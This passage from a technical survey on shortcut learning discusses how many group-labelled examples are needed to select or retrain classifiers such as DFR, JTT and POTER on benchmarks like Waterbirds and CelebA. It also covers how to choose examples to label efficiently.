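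A group's accuracy, measured on $n$ members, has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true accuracy. If the group makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, finding $n$ members by labelling random examples takes $n/\pi$ labels on average. The table applies these formulas to a group that makes up 1% of the data. The third column gives the approximate chance that a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores higher than one with 70%, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

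| Group members | Standard error at 80% | Chance of ranking 80% above 70% | Random examples to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 70% | 1,000 |
| 25 | 8.0 points | 79% | 2,500 |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 88% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 95% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 99% | 20,000 |

Fifty members are enough for rough comparisons, but finding them takes about 5,000 labels, and even then the developer would find fewer than 50 almost half the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 50, the developer would need about 6,200 labels. Two models tested on the same examples tend to fail on the same difficult ones, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than the table suggests.

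If a group has only two members, some mediocre candidates in a long search will almost certainly classify both correctly by chance, as the section on class accuracy showed. A good model would probably tie with them at 100% on that group. The lowest group accuracy would then come from another group, which could break the tie in favour of the candidate that relies most on the bias.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods with little data and the same strong correlation in the training and validation sets. It concludes that the scarcity of minority examples made model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable. But inaccurate group labels contributed to the poor choice described in the previous section, so that case doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity.

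### When a small validation set is enough

Liu and colleagues tested how few labels JTT needs by tuning it on smaller subsets of the official validation sets. The group counts below assume that each subset kept the original proportions.

| Part of the set | Waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy | Blond men in CelebA | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
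| One fifth | about 27 | 84.0% | about 36 | 81.1% |
| One tenth | about 13 | 86.9% | about 18 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | about 7 | 76.0% | about 9 | 82.2% |

Accuracy dropped by more than 10 points on Waterbirds at the smallest size but did not drop on CelebA. The caption of the original table attributes the drop to CelebA, but the drop is in the Waterbirds numbers.

Nine labelled examples of blond men can be enough to choose between models that differ widely. JTT scored 40.6% when tuned by average accuracy and 81.1% when tuned by worst-group accuracy. On nine examples, the better of these two models would score higher about 97% of the time. If the true accuracies were 81% and 76%, the better model would score higher only about 60% of the time. A handful of labels is therefore enough to rule out a badly biased model, but too few to choose reliably between good models with similar accuracy.

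The Waterbirds figures also understate how many images a developer would have to label. Images of waterbirds on land make up 11% of the official validation set but only 1.2% of the training set. A tenth of the official validation set is 120 images, 13 of which show waterbirds on land. A developer would have to label about 1,100 randomly chosen training images to find as many.

### Retraining the last layer

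Developers can also train on the labelled examples. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this by changing only the last layer of a finished network. That layer computes the class scores

$$s(x)=W\varphi(x)+b$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the list of feature values produced by the rest of the network, and $W$ and $b$ are the layer's parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
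3. Take the same number of labelled examples from each group.
4. Fit new values of $W$ and $b$ to these examples.

An ERM network may have learned features of both the bird and the background but give the background too much weight. In the group-balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so fitting the last layer on that set shifts weight to the bird. A small set can be enough because the last layer has few parameters. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and two classes, it has 4,098 of the network's more than 20 million parameters.

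The groups must be equal in size, so the smallest one limits the size of the set. A balanced set of four groups has 200 images if there are 50 waterbirds on land, but only eight if there are two, and then almost all of the developer's labels go unused.

The labelled examples should also be ones the network was not trained on. Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on CelebA for a version of DFR that retrains on group-labelled training images. In the comparison by Ghaznavi and colleagues, DFR retrained on held-out images and reached 88.3%. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap fits Kumar's finding that a converged network's losses no longer distinguish the conflicting training examples from the rest.

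### Spending labels on training or on selection

The case for training on scarce labels is that selection can only choose among existing models. If they all rely on the background, selection can't produce a better one even with perfect labels, but retraining can. Asaad and colleagues report results for three methods that all had the same labelled validation sets.

| Method | Use of the labelled set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
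|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Selection | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| DFR | Retraining and selection | 89.0% | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| GERNE | Selection | 90.2% | 86.3% | 71.0% |

Selecting ERM models by group labels gave the same scores as worst-class selection. DFR, which used the labels to retrain the last layer, beat ERM by 20 points on Waterbirds and 29 points on CelebA. But GERNE, which used the labels only for selection, matched or beat DFR on all three datasets. Labels are therefore more useful for training than for selecting among ordinary ERM models, but they can be as useful for selection when the search also includes good debiased models.

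In DFR's own results, its score on CelebA was 73.7% without group labels, almost 13 points lower than with them. On Waterbirds, it still scored 89.0% without them because the validation set was balanced.

All these figures come from validation sets with more than a hundred members of the smallest group. There is less evidence from smaller sets. Jo and colleagues reduced the size of the group-labelled reference set that POTER uses to weight the Waterbirds training images.

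| Reference images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 599 | 90.9% |
| About 150 | 91.1% |
| About 60 | 89.8% |

If the sample of 60 kept the original proportions, about 13 of its images showed waterbirds on land. POTER uses features from a pretrained network to compare each training image with reference images of the same class. It gives less weight to training images in regions of feature space that are overrepresented in the training set relative to the reference set. A few reference images can therefore influence the weights of many training images.

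However, Jo and colleagues kept all other settings unchanged, and apparently still chose models with the full labelled validation set of 1,199 images. The experiment therefore shows that about 60 labelled images can guide training, but it doesn't show that they are enough to run the whole method. POTER also tolerated errors in the reference set fairly well, with a worst-group accuracy of 82.5% when 30% of the set's class labels were flipped.

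Using every label for training leaves none for checking the result, and DFR still has settings to choose, such as the strength of the penalty on the last layer. If a developer with 50 members of the rare group trained on 40 and kept 10 for selection, the standard error of the group's measured accuracy would be 12.6 points at an accuracy of 80%. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The developer divides them into five parts, retrains the last layer five times with a different part held out each time, and combines the five scores. This is practical because retraining one layer is quick, while repeating full training for every setting would take much more compute. The combined score covers all 50 members, although each of the five models is trained on only 40.

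### Choosing which examples to label

Most labels in a random sample go to common groups, so a developer can find rare examples faster by labelling those that a biased model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the JTT helper's mistakes came from the worst group, which gives an estimate of how much labelling this saves. The last two columns assume a large pool of data with the same proportions.

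| Dataset | Share of all examples | Share of mistakes | Random labels to find 50 | Labels among mistakes to find 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 4,200 | 260 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 5,600 | 530 |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 5,600 | 640 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 5,000 | 2,300 |

Labelling only the mistakes would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about 9 to 16 on the first three datasets, but only about 2 on MultiNLI. These estimates are optimistic because Liu and colleagues used group labels to tune the helper's training time.

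Finding a model's mistakes requires class labels for the whole pool, but finding disagreements between two models also works on unlabelled data. The developer could compare an early checkpoint, which relies more on the bias, with a later one, and have annotators label the examples on which the two disagree. Suppose the checkpoints disagree on 60% of the examples in a group that makes up 1% of the pool, and on 3% of all others. About 17% of the disagreements then belong to the rare group, so finding 50 members takes about 300 labels instead of the 5,000 needed with random sampling. The pool must contain about 8,300 examples to supply that many disagreements. If both checkpoints rely on the bias equally, they agree on most conflicting examples and the method finds few of them.

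Examples chosen by disagreement are better for retraining than for model selection, because they aren't representative of their group. They leave out the waterbirds on land that both models get right and, more seriously, those that both get wrong. A candidate's accuracy on the chosen images can therefore differ greatly from its accuracy on all waterbirds on land.

Labelling some of the agreements as well corrects this. If annotators label every disagreement and a random tenth of the agreements, each example from the random tenth should count ten times. With $q_i$ as the probability that example $i$ entered the labelled sample, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the candidate classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise, the group's accuracy is approximately

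$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_g=\frac{\sum_{i\in g}c_i/q_i}{\sum_{i\in g}1/q_i}$$

In the example above, a pool of 8,300 has about 83 members of the rare group. The models disagree on about 50 of them, and labelling a tenth of the examples the models agree on adds only three or four of the other 33. Those three or four stand for 40% of the group, so one more mistake among them lowers the estimated accuracy by about 12 points. Finding them also takes about 800 labels, more than twice as many as the disagreements need.
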